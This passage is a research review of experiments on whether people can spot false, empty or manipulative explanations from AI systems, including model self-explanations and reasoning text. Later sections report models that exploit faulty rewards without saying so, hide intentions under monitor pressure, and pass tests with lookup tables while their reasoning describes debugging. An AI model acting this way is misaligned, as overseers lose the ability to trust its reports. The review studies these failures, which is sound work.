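Zhang and colleagues also conclude that people can't reliably detect made-up facts, because the students' markings had no significant relationship to which explanations contained them. The data are too imprecise to support this conclusion. The estimated odds ratio was 1.6, but given its standard error, the true value could be anywhere from about 0.3, meaning students flagged false explanations less often than true ones, to about 10, meaning they were good at spotting them.

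### Hiding what a model relies on

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, tried to make people trust a model they would reject if they understood it. They showed 47 law students a list of 37 facts about defendants and asked which ones a model should use to predict whether someone released on bail would flee or commit another crime. The students most wanted to leave out race and gender, and to include earlier jail terms and missed court dates. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender but left out earlier jail terms and missed court dates.

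An algorithm produced three explanations of this model, each a short list of if-then rules. Each list matched the model's predictions for at least 97% of the defendants in the test data. In the main experiment, 41 of the students each saw one of these lists or the model's own rules, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What students saw | Race and gender in the rules | Jail terms and missed court dates in the rules | Same prediction as the model | Students who would trust the model |
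|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with all four factors | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with none of the four | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with only the factors students wanted | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students, so the percentages are rough, but the gap between 9.1% and 88% is too wide to be due to chance. The students' written reasons depended mainly on whether the rules mentioned race and gender, and nearly everyone who saw those factors rejected the model. The others drew a reasonable conclusion from a false list of factors, despite a warning that the explanations showed only correlations, not causes.

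When a defendant is a man under 35 who has no previous convictions, doesn't pay rent and earns little, the model rates him "not risky" if he is white and "risky" if he is African American. The explanation that 88% of students found reassuring is therefore false, because it implies that his race should make no difference.

Lakkaraju and Bastani also prove that an explanation can match every prediction a model makes and still name the wrong factor. Suppose that two facts about each case, x₁ and x₂, always have the same value. If the model answers "yes" when x₂ ≥ 0, an explanation that says it answers "yes" when x₁ ≥ 0 will match the model's answer in every such case. Similarly, a reward model that rewards an answer's length (x₂) can seem to reward its amount of accurate detail (x₁) if the two always go together. In practice the two facts need not match perfectly, as long as someone can reconstruct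 the unacceptable factors well enough from the acceptable ones.

A false explanation of a reward model could therefore mislead people in the same way. But the students judged whether to deploy a model, and nobody asked them whether they believed the explanation. They also read that it came from "state-of-the-art" machine learning, which may have made them less suspicious.

In a follow-up, six other students could query the model, for instance about how it treated defendants of different races, and only one trusted it. Six people are too few for a reliable estimate, and these students already knew which factors worried them. People who don't suspect that a reward model favours longer answers may never think to ask about it.

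The bail explanation worked partly because the researchers had asked the students beforehand what they wanted to see. In *Do User-Aligned Explanations Steer Human Decisions?*, Yang, Kagawa and Baba (2026) inferred the criteria that each of 167 people used to make decisions. They then varied how closely an AI's explanations matched those criteria, even where a closer match made the explanations inaccurate. Closer matches led people to agree with the AI's advice more often in two of three tasks. In the third, which had high stakes, closer matches mainly improved people's ratings and didn't lead to better decisions.

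### Reasons with little or nothing in them

Eiband and colleagues tested a more extreme case in *The impact of placebic explanations on trust in intelligent systems* (2019), borrowing from psychology the idea of a reason that contains no information. Such explanations can affect trust about as much as real ones do, according to the summary by Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023), in *My, my, how can I resist you?*

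Spillner and colleagues' own experiment had a much weaker result. They asked 80 people whether each of ten old Eurovision songs had come first or last, based on the lyrics and a 20-second clip. Participants then saw predictions from a fake AI and could change their answers. The software set the predictions so that half were right and about half contradicted the participant's choice. Half of the participants also saw an explanation that ChatGPT had written around a randomly chosen line of the lyrics.

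These explanations didn't make people follow the AI. When it disagreed with them, people switched to its answer only about 8% of the time, with or without explanations. Seven of the 40 people who saw explanations switched at least once, compared with ten of the 40 who didn't see them. Those who saw explanations reported slightly more trust, with a median of −0.22 against −0.55 on a scale from −2 to 2, but only 31 people completed that questionnaire. None of these differences was statistically significant.

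People may keep their own answer for reasons other than doubting the explanation. Spillner and colleagues suggest that participants may have become more attached to their first answer because they chose it before seeing the AI's prediction. Of the 23 people who commented on how plausible the explanations were, only two called them implausible. Five found them plausible but thought the AI had too little information, and one noticed that different explanations contradicted each other. Nobody remarked that some explanations included praise for the singer's delivery or the tempo, although the researchers had told participants that the AI had data only on the artist, country and lyrics.

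Participants were much easier to sway in an experiment on choosing a driving route. To deceive them, Masters, Gallagher and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explainable AI*, used published findings about which explanations people like. Each of 50 participants chose a route on a map that showed the travel times. An AI agent then recommended another route, which was usually longer, and the participant chose again. In the researchers' scenario, a shop owner pays to have drivers sent past the shop.

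One agent gave a long, truthful lecture about topography and traffic signals that contained nothing useful about the choice, and another compared its route only with slower ones. Each changed people's choices more than 43% of the time. An agent that recited formulas changed them 15% of the time, and one that flattered the driver's "discerning taste" changed them 18% of the time. Of the 50 participants, 44 changed their minds at least once, and the same number said they would install one of the agents in their car.

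Another agent made a bad recommendation without explaining it and succeeded only 10.7% of the time. But it also ranked the routes by speed, which made the bad recommendation easy to spot, so the missing explanation can't account for the whole difference. No agent gave an honest explanation, so we can't tell whether the deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest ones would have been.

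The shop owner's scheme resembles a misleading account of an objective, because the agent serves one aim while talking about another. But the participants chose routes and didn't say what they thought the agent was trying to achieve.

Accurate facts can have a similar effect on how people see a model's decisions. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a model that predicts that Black men will fail the bar exam, which American lawyers must pass, and that everyone else will pass. Each of 83 people reviewed eight candidates. One group saw each candidate's profile and the model's prediction. A second group also saw figures on the model's accuracy, and a third saw all of this plus profiles of similar candidates and charts of the candidate's scores.

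All of this information was correct, but none of it showed that the model used only race and gender. Predicting a pass for everyone would have been right 94.8% of the time, so the model's 93.7% accuracy was less impressive than it sounds. People who saw all of the information agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the other two groups. They also trusted it more than the group that saw the least.

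The effect on judgements of fairness was less consistent. Extra information made people rate the model as fairer with respect to race, but didn't significantly change their ratings of gender bias, overall bias or ethics. In the group with the least information, 12 of 28 people mentioned possible unfairness involving race or gender, a higher share than in either of the other groups. But nobody in any group fully worked out the model's rule, and only three people came close to part of it.

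### How wrong an explanation can be before people notice

Most of these experiments compare a good explanation with a bad one. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) varied the degree of error. The researchers showed 200 people wavy lines that a simulated AI sorted into two classes, depending on whether one short stretch of the line contained a peak or a valley. A coloured highlight was supposed to mark that stretch, but for some groups the researchers shifted it so that it only partly covered the right place. Participants predicted the AI's answer 20 times with feedback, then 20 times without. Guessing would be right half the time.

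| Share of the highlight in the right place | Correct predictions without feedback | People who described the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

People's sense of understanding fell much less than their performance. When all the highlights were correct, 59% of people said they understood how the AI worked. When 70% of the highlights were correct, 40% still said so, and when 55% were correct, 37% did, even though both groups predicted hardly better than chance and had seen the right answer after each of the 20 practice rounds.

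Successful predictions didn't prove understanding either. Among people with fully correct highlights, 23 predicted at least 80% of the AI's answers, but only 12 described the right pattern and nine described a wrong one. Some may have found an abstract pattern hard to put into words. Others may have been like the warehouse worker who predicts the robot's preferences perfectly while believing that it is rewarded for speed.

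Other experiments had different results on how much harm a bad explanation does. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that uninformative explanations made people worse at predicting an image classifier, and suggests that a wrong explanation is worse than none. But in the Pacman study by Huber and colleagues, people learned something from altered pictures that were mostly wrong about the agent's next move. Baer and colleagues also cite studies in which people trusted a system more after seeing incorrect explanations, and others in which nonsensical explanations damaged trust.

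*Assessing the trustworthiness and acceptability of explanations for machine learning* (Aziz, 2026), a thesis from LUT University in Finland, tested whether people could recognise faithful explanations. Eight people judged 100 decisions by a model that detects hate speech. They saw each decision alone and with three kinds of explanation written by a GPT language model, and rated each version for plausibility, faithfulness and trustworthiness. Their faithfulness ratings had almost no correlation with Aziz's measure of faithfulness (below 0.03, where 1 would be perfect agreement). Average trust when the model misclassified was 96% to 98% of its level when the model was right.

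The result on faithfulness is weaker than it looks because Aziz counted an explanation as faithful if it matched the words that human annotators had marked as their reasons for a label. The model may have relied on other words. By Jacovi and Goldberg's definitions, this measure is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. The finding about trust doesn't depend on this measure, but it comes from only eight people.

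Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, had 136 people work with an AI that answered questions about a passage of text and was right half the time. People rated explanations of its correct answers as better and more helpful than explanations of its wrong ones, perhaps because they could look for the answer in the passage. But those who trusted the AI more and were more satisfied with its explanations tended to perform worse. People who saw the type of explanation rated lowest for helpfulness, quality, satisfaction and trust had the best average score, though scores did not differ significantly between types.

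### False explanations of the world

In the largest of these experiments, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025, *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*) asked 589 people to rate either 20 news headlines or 20 trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). An AI then told them whether each statement was true or false, sometimes wrongly, and they could revise their rating. For some participants, the AI also gave a reason, which the researchers had produced by having GPT-3 complete the phrase "This is true because" or "This is false because".

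A wrong label alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in the false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in the true ones by another 0.72. The explanations therefore had an effect, but a smaller one than the labels alone.

Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for one kind of headline and 0.29 for the other. Danry and colleagues suggest that novelty and emotion may explain this, as they do for fake news. A simpler possibility is that people's first answers were often right, so honest explanations mostly confirmed them and left less room for change.

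Some of the deceptive explanations were logically invalid, meaning that the reason wouldn't have established the conclusion even if it had been true. People's belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower with these explanations than with logically valid deceptive ones. For true headlines, the difference wasn't significant.

This evidence bears only indirectly on reward signals. People may already have views on the public claim in a headline, and the explanation argues for or against that claim. An explanation of a reward instead gives the cause of a score, and readers usually have no earlier belief to compare it with. That might make false explanations of a reward easier to accept. But people may also care less about a reward signal and be more willing to admit that they don't know. Their partial resistance to illogical explanations would also help little, since a short claim such as "the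 model rewards accurate detail" contains no faulty step to notice.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) describes a related experiment on whether people believe a language model's answers. It defines false trust as the share of wrong answers among the answers people judged correct, and compares types of explanation with 25 people in each group. False trust was very high for one type, and lowest when the explanation covered both the merits and the weaknesses of the answer. People can use an objection to an answer if they can check the answer, but how they judge the reasoning text behind it is a separate question.

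### Whether expertise protects

Knowing the subject seems to help when people can use that knowledge to check the explanation. Baer and colleagues describe an experiment by Morrison and colleagues in which people identified birds with the help of an AI. Incorrect explanations reduced their accuracy, especially among non-experts. An expert can look at the bird and see that the explanation doesn't fit. The law students in the bail study couldn't do the same, because they couldn't tell from what they knew about bail that a list of rules had left out race.

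In Danry and colleagues' experiment, people who rated their own knowledge of a topic more highly were more likely to believe false headlines after reading deceptive explanations. People who did better on a test of resisting quick, intuitive answers had no significant advantage. Self-rated knowledge may reflect confidence more than expertise, and the researchers didn't test what participants actually knew.

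In *The Who in Explainable AI* (2021), Ehsan, Passi and colleagues compared 96 students taking a university AI course with 53 people who had no AI background. Everyone watched videos of three robots fetching supplies across a field of boulders and a river of lava. The robots used the same decision method, learned from rewards, and made identical moves, but each explained its moves differently.

One robot gave reasons for its moves in everyday language. A text generator wrote these reasons as though a person had made the move and were thinking aloud. Another robot only announced its moves. The third displayed its estimates of the future reward for each action without labels, so viewers couldn't tell what the numbers meant or which action each belonged to. Participants ranked the robots on confidence, intelligence, friendliness, how understandable they were, and whether they deserved a second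 chance after failing.

One robot gave reasons that were designed to be satisfying and plausible but didn't come from the reward estimates that determined its moves. The AI students ranked it above both other robots on all five qualities, even though they knew how such robots learn. People without an AI background clearly preferred it to the robot that announced its moves, but only on friendliness.

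The unlabelled numbers impressed both groups more than they should have. The AI students found the robot with the numbers harder to understand than the one that announced its moves, but ranked it as more intelligent. Overall, the AI students' odds of ranking it highly were about twice those of the group without an AI background. Many AI students thought they could use the numbers to diagnose faults, even when they didn't know what the numbers meant. Some people without an AI background took the numbers as a sign of intelligence because they couldn't understand them.

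A few students worked out that the robot chose the action with the highest number, and fewer still guessed that the numbers had to do with rewards. Even those students could have learned only which action the robot valued most, not what had earned it rewards in training. The experiment measured impressions of the robots, not belief in a false statement, and third-year students on an AI course have less experience than people who train such systems professionally.

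## Studies of how people read a model's own account of its reasons

The reasons that impressed those AI students came from a text generator that had no influence on the robot's moves. Language models write their own reasons, so they seem like a better source of explanations. Many current models produce step-by-step reasoning text before they answer, and people can read it to try to learn what training rewarded. If a model keeps mentioning test cases while it writes code, a reader may well conclude that passing tests raised its score.

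That conclusion may be right, but the text is weaker evidence for it than it looks. A model doesn't normally see its reward function, and training adjusts its weights without leaving a written record for it to consult later. When the score depends only on the final answer and its format, as it did for DeepSeek-R1's reasoning tasks, a misleading account of how the model reached its answer doesn't lower the score.

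*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) gives three more reasons to doubt any explanation a model gives of its own output. The model generates the explanation the same way it generates the answer, without information about how it reached that answer. Asking for an explanation can also change the answer. And because models tend to agree with their users and flatter them, an explanation may match what the user already believes. These reasons don't show that any particular explanation is false.

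### Finding the sentence that made a difference

Before readers can use reasoning text as an explanation, they need to be able to tell which sentences influenced the later ones. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested this ability. They had two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, solve 15 simple maths problems. They then deleted one sentence of the reasoning text, kept the rest, and had the model rewrite a later sentence. By their definition, sentence c influences a later sentence t if

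M(q, all sentences before t) ≉ M(q, all sentences before t except c)

Here M is the next sentence the model writes, q is the problem, and ≉ means the two results differ in meaning. The model always output its most likely next word, so random variation could not cause a difference. Another language model rated the similarity of the old and new sentences on a ten-point scale. The researchers counted scores of 2 or less as a change and 8 or more as no change. They checked 200 of these classifications by hand and agreed with all of them.

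Each test question showed a problem, the reasoning text up to a target sentence, and four earlier sentences as options. Participants had to pick the only option whose deletion changed the target. As a hint, they saw how the target would begin with that sentence deleted. Eighty people with university degrees answered all 50 questions, and the best scorers earned a bonus.

They were right 29.0% of the time on average, when guessing would give 25%. Scores ranged from 12% to 48%. Neither a scientific or technical background, further education, nor experience with AI made a significant difference. People who took longer over a question were no more likely to get it right, and people's expected scores didn't predict their actual scores.

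On 25 of the questions, at least half of the participants chose the same answer, but that answer was correct on only 10 of them (40%). The paper's abstract gives 42%, which is not possible with 25 questions, because 10 correct answers make 40% and 11 make 44%.

Scores also depended on which model had written the text. People got 37.8% right for DeepSeek-R1 and 20.9% for Qwen3, which is worse than guessing. Levy and colleagues consider the failure universal, since nobody reached 50%. However, participants often chose the same answers, so the averages depend heavily on which 50 questions were in the test. A different set might have raised or lowered them by several points.

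### What deleting a sentence measures

In one question, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the problem asks for his weekly total. The target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." These are the options:

- **A:** a remark that James is doing sprints
- **B:** a restatement of the problem, including the 60 metres
- **C:** "Hmm, let me break this down step by step."
- **D:** "First, let's understand the components here."

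The correct answer is C, although someone looking for the source of the number would choose B. Deleting B makes no difference, presumably because the number is still in the problem. With C deleted, the model's next sentence begins "So first, maybe I should find".

Sentence C affects what the model writes next, perhaps only by making a list of facts a more natural continuation than a plan. It is not a reason to believe that a sprint is 60 metres long, so the deletion test may detect sensitivity to wording rather than the reasons participants were looking for.

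Several other questions support this objection. In one, the model works out the cost of 16 glasses and then writes "Wait, is that right?" Most participants who agreed on an answer chose the calculation of the discounted price, but the influential sentence was "Okay, let's see" at the beginning. In another, participants correctly saw that "Let me calculate 25% of 16" had influenced a sentence dividing 16 by 4. Without the earlier sentence, the model starts multiplying 16 by 0.25 instead. This is the same calculation done differently, but the test counts it as a change.

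Always choosing the most likely word makes the problem worse. If deleting a sentence lowers a word's probability from 51% to 49%, the model may choose a different word and then write a different sentence. Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that even removing a comma can change a language model's output, and they consider deletion a poor way to test the model's explanations.

The objection doesn't invalidate the result, though. Participants were told to look for the sentence whose absence would change the target, and some of the influential sentences contained relevant facts. In a problem about counting sheep, the target multiplied Seattle's 20 sheep by four, and the influential sentence was "Seattle has 20 sheep." Most people chose a different sentence there too. Levy and colleagues have shown that people are bad at predicting how a model reacts to an edit. This is a reason to distrust claims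 to know from the text alone what drove the model, but predicting badly isn't the same as believing a false explanation.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured a step's influence on the final answer instead of on the next sentence. At each point in the reasoning, they had the model continue 50 times and counted how often it reached the answer it had originally given. The importance of a step is

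A = Q − V

where V is the chance of reaching that answer just before the step and Q is the chance just after it. In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error. One of these sentences changed nothing. The other led it to a wrong sign in a coordinate and raised the chance from about 52% to about 94%.

Steps that matter this much are rare. In a small Qwen model, only about 2% of steps shifted the chance by more than ten percentage points, and responses to easy problems were the least likely to contain one. Levy and colleagues took their problems from GSM8K, one of the easiest sets, and their models solved every one. Many of their participants' questions were therefore probably about the wording of an argument that would have reached the right answer anyway.

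Important steps aren't much easier to identify from the text when importance is measured by the final answer. Du and colleagues asked language models to pick out these steps, and the best model scored about a ninth of the maximum that noise in the data allowed. Models trained for the task reached about half of that maximum when the original answer was wrong, but only 10% to 20% when it was right. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports a similar result for steps a model needs to reach the right answer. The researchers could identify these steps from the model's internal activity but not accurately from its text. The readers in both studies were language models, so people might do better or worse.

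People can read reasoning text well for other purposes, such as finding mistakes. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, planted a single mistake in some of GPT-5's solutions and had 50 people look for it. With plain step-by-step text, participants located the mistake 95.5% of the time and wrongly reported mistakes in 7.7% of the correct solutions. With the most popular format, which puts a plan before the solution, the figures were 57.1% and 19.2%.

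But when Lim and colleagues asked which step led most directly to the answer, participants often disagreed. Agreement ranged from 0.11 to 0.37 across the formats, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Readers can find a mistake by checking each step against the problem, but they can't work out from the problem which step influenced the model, nor could they work out what training rewarded.

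### Spotting wrong answers

Developers and users often read reasoning text to decide whether to trust an answer they can't check themselves. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* recreated this situation with hard maths, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. Each of the 125 participants, who had all finished secondary school, saw eight problems with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong, and earned 25 cents for each answer they judged correctly.

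One group saw only the answers. Another also saw DeepSeek-R1's reasoning text, and a third saw a summary of that text. For the remaining groups, a different model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote an explanation afterwards that argued either for the answer or both for and against it. The last column of the table gives the share of responses in which people said the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer.

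| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct verdicts | Found it helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | – |
| Reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 56.5% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 64.0% |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 72.4% |

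The paper concludes that reasoning text and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative", and that only two-sided arguments helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Its figures don't support this for reasoning text. People who saw reasoning text accepted more right answers and no more wrong ones than people who saw only the answer, and they judged answers as accurately as people who saw two-sided arguments. False trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest with no explanation (47.3%), compared with 41.9% with reasoning text and 40.9% with two-sided arguments.

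The results for one-sided arguments fit the paper's conclusion better, since these arguments raised acceptance of wrong answers a little as well. But each acceptance rate is based on only about 100 verdicts, so most of the differences between groups could be due to chance.

The helpfulness ratings bear more directly on what people accept as an explanation. People found DeepSeek-V3's one-sided arguments the most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answers, although DeepSeek-V3 took no part in producing those answers. They found the actual reasoning text the least helpful. That text may be a flawed record, but it came from the model that gave the answers.

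People accepted 86.7% of the answers whose reasoning text they called helpful, and 55.8% of their verdicts on those answers were correct. They accepted 35.6% of the answers whose reasoning text they called unhelpful, and 66.7% of those verdicts were correct. They rated the text after giving their verdicts, so some may have called it helpful because they had already decided that the answer was right.

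### Predicting what a model will do

A good explanation should also help people predict what a model will do in other cases. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) describes GPT-4 answering that a bacon sandwich is hard to find in Casablanca, and explaining that most Moroccans are Muslim and don't commonly eat pork. Anyone who believed this explanation would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 answered that pork belly isn't hard to find there.

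The researchers generated many such follow-up questions and measured precision:

precision = correct predictions ÷ follow-up questions that the explanation allows a reader to answer

On yes-or-no questions about general knowledge, people who relied on the explanations correctly predicted GPT-3.5's answers about 77% of the time and GPT-4's 81% to 84% of the time. When the researchers made a model justify the answer it had not chosen, precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, so the measure could detect a bad explanation.

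Chen and colleagues also used a task that resembles the work of a reward model, in which the language model chose which of two replies people had preferred and explained its choice. Precision was higher, at 85% to 93%. But GPT-4 made the predictions in place of human readers, partly because people often disagreed about what an explanation implied. The choices being explained could also have served as a reward signal, but nobody used them to train another system.

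For the yes-or-no questions, people also rated how plausible each explanation was. When Chen and colleagues compared four explanations of the same answerable question, they found almost no correlation between plausibility and precision (0.012 by one method and 0.021 by another). Different people's plausibility ratings correlated with each other at almost 0.4, so noisy ratings can't explain the result. Training models to give explanations that people like might make the explanations more appealing without making them better at revealing what the model does.

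Explanations can still carry useful information on average, even if people can't tell the more informative ones from the rest. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) found that explanations helped both people and language models predict another model's answers to altered questions. The average gain was about 30 percentage points when a weaker language model made the predictions and 15 when a stronger one did. Some of that gain may have come from the predicting models guessing more often, since they could decline to predict.

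In both studies, explanations written after the answer were about as useful for prediction as reasoning written before it. An explanation can evidently help with prediction even if it played no part in producing the answer.

Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, offer the clearest contrary evidence on plausibility. They used activation patching, which copies part of a model's internal activity from one run into another. They first ran the model on a question, then changed a few words so that the right answer was different and ran it again. By copying one piece of activity at a time from the original run into the altered one, they could see which pieces brought back the original answer. This produced a map of what mattered for the answer. They made a similar map for the explanation and scored faithfulness by how closely the two matched:

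faithfulness = 1 − cosine distance(explanation map, answer map)

A score of 1 means the maps have the same pattern. In tests of six versions of Google's Gemma 2 model, ranging from 2 to 27 billion parameters, those with more plausible explanations also tended to have higher faithfulness scores. The three versions with further training to follow instructions generally did better on both measures.

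Yeo and colleagues urge caution because six models is a very small sample. GPT-4o, rather than people, rated plausibility, using six questions. One asked whether the explanation accurately reflected the model's decision-making. GPT-4o could not check this, so its plausibility score includes a guess about faithfulness.

Matching maps also don't guarantee that an explanation names the right cause. In Jacovi and Goldberg's invented film review, the word "Iran" determines the verdict, but the explanation gives the film's length as the reason. If "Iran" also led the model to write that explanation, the maps could match closely even though the explanation is false.

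Both results can be true. Yeo and colleagues compared averages for whole models, and a more capable model may write explanations that are both more convincing and more faithful. Chen and colleagues compared explanations of the same question. Someone deciding whether to believe a particular explanation is in the situation Chen and colleagues studied, where the more convincing explanation was no more likely to be right.

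### Models that exploit a faulty reward

A model that has learned to exploit a flaw in its reward function allows a more direct test, because researchers know what raised its score and can check whether its reasoning text mentions the exploit. Chen, Benton and colleagues ran this test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They also put hints in questions and checked whether models that used a hint mentioned it.

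*One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) reports that the models disclosed the hint in well under 20% of cases. Training that rewarded correct answers raised that rate at first but soon stopped helping. Models that exploited a faulty reward did not mention this in their reasoning, even though nobody had trained them against a monitor, and such training might have taught them to leave it out. The paper also describes experiments by Baker and colleagues in which heavy training pressure led models to hide such intentions.

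Later reviews suggest that disclosure depends on the task. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes evidence that training can make models use shortcuts more without a matching increase in how often they mention them. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models often reveal a plan to exploit the reward when the exploit takes exploration and several steps of reasoning, but often don't when it is simple. This makes sense if a model has to write out its reasoning to work out a complicated exploit but not to carry out a simple one. Silence about a flaw in the reward is therefore poor evidence that the model isn't exploiting it, especially when the exploit is easy.

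Even if a model mentioned the hint, that wouldn't show that the rest of its reasoning affected the answer. Du and colleagues gave a small model 100 descriptions of personal conflicts in which most readers blamed the writer, and added a hint that the writer was not in the wrong. The model's answer matched the hint 95% of the time when the hint was present and 37% of the time when it was absent. At least one reasoning step clearly changed the probability of the final answer in 58% of responses without the hint, but in only 15% with it. In most cases the answer was already settled before the reasoning began, and the reasoning was closer to a rationalization.

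*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) studies a case in which a model's reasoning would mislead someone about the reward. The model receives faulty code and some tests, and its reward depends on passing them. It can pass with a lookup table that stores the expected output for each test but solves nothing else, while its reasoning text may describe a search for the bug. Someone who read only that text could reasonably think that training had rewarded debugging, though a programmer who opened the code would see the table at once. The researchers use automatic checks to count how often the reasoning also contains the lookup code, so their results don't show how many human readers would believe the story about the bug.

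## Psychology experiments on why empty or false explanations satisfy

Programmers who fix a program have usually looked for the bug, so a reader who believes a model's account of looking for one is applying a sensible rule to an unusual case. Psychologists have studied habits like this for about fifty years. Most of their experiments concern strangers, household devices or imaginary diseases, so applying the results to reward signals takes some inference.

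### Reasons that contain no information

In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) had an experimenter approach 120 people at a university copying machine and ask to use it first. Some heard no reason, some heard a real one ("because I'm in a rush"), and others heard "because I have to make copies", which is true of everyone at a copier. The favour was small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if the experimenter had more.

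| Share who agreed | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% of 15 | 93% of 15 | 94% of 16 |
| Large favour | 24% of 25 | 24% of 25 | 42% of 24 |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one for small favours. Langer and colleagues concluded that people follow a script of agreeing to any favour that comes with a reason, and that they start to consider the reason itself when the favour would inconvenience them.

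This experiment's famous result is a difference of five people, with 14 of 15 agreeing when given the empty reason and 9 of 15 when given none. Gelman (2024), in *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, calculates that across both sizes of favour the empty reason raised agreement by 12.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 11, so the true effect could easily be zero. When Folkes (1985), in *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, partly repeated the experiment, people agreed less often to "because I don't want to wait" than to "because I feel really sick", so they were evidently listening. Langer and colleagues replied that people are mindful at some times and not at others, which is a much weaker claim than the one business books repeat.

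Letting a stranger go first at the copier also doesn't require believing anything. For a reward signal, the nearest equivalent to the reason given at the copier is a circular explanation, such as "the answer scored highly because training rewards good answers". A casual reader might accept that more readily than a developer about to spend a month on retraining, but the copier data are too limited to show whether this is so.

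### Feeling that one understands

Rozenblit and Keil (2002), in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*, asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. Participants rated their understanding lower after writing out, step by step, how some of the devices work. The drop was smaller for procedures and film plots, which people can check by running through them in their heads. Fernbach and colleagues (2013) found a similar drop when people explained how political policies would work. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argues that scientists may overestimate their understanding too.

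Most people would feel they understood the explanation "training rewarded helpfulness." If asked to write out, step by step, how a network turns a paragraph into a helpfulness score, they would soon get stuck. Their sense of understanding should hold up better for "training rewarded length," because anyone can count words.

Irrelevant detail can also make an explanation more satisfying. Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008), in *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, had people rate good and bad explanations of psychological findings. The bad ones mostly restated the finding. Some versions also mentioned brain areas, which added nothing to the argument. These mentions made the bad explanations more satisfying to people without training and to students on a neuroscience course, but not to experts.

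This finding has held up better than the copier finding, though the effect is usually small and varies a lot between experiments. It tends to be stronger when people rate their satisfaction than when they judge whether an explanation is convincing. In *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, 322 people judged similar explanations and also found longer ones more satisfying. *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect again with students and online. According to a summary by The Field Guide, the original result did not fully hold up.

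The related claim that brain images make articles more convincing has weaker support. Michael and colleagues (2013) combined data from the original study with ten experiments of their own and concluded that adding a brain image has little or no influence on whether readers agree with an article.

If the effect carries over to AI, a sentence about "attention heads" or "latent features" could make a poor explanation of a reward more satisfying to people who can't tell that the sentence is irrelevant. They might still not believe the explanation, just as some students in Zhang and colleagues' rescue experiment liked explanations they had noticed were wrong.

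### How people explain their own choices

A reward model learns from people's choices between answers, so one way to find out what it rewards is to ask those people why they chose as they did. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) suggests that their reasons may be wrong. The researchers laid out four identical pairs of stockings and asked 52 shoppers which was the best quality. Shoppers chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

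In an older experiment that Nisbett and Wilson retell, Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. When they were stuck, he casually set a cord swinging. Typically within 45 seconds, they tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum. Some had earlier seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, a hint he had established was useless. All of these people said the useless hint had helped them and denied that the swinging cord, the actual cause, had helped.

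Nisbett and Wilson propose that people explain a choice by judging which causes would plausibly lead to it, as an outsider would, rather than by consulting a record of how they made it. Nisbett and Bellows tested this by varying five facts about a job applicant, such as whether she was attractive, had excellent grades or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. Participants rated the applicant, then said how much each fact had affected their ratings. Their reports correlated with the true effects at 0.94 for her intelligence, but at −0.31 for how much they liked her, 0.14 for how sympathetic they expected her to be and 0.11 for how flexible. Other people, who guessed at the effects without seeing the application, gave almost the same answers.

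So the reports were accurate when the common-sense theory was correct, but nearly worthless otherwise. Similarly, a plausible explanation of a reward should be right when the actual cause is a plausible one.

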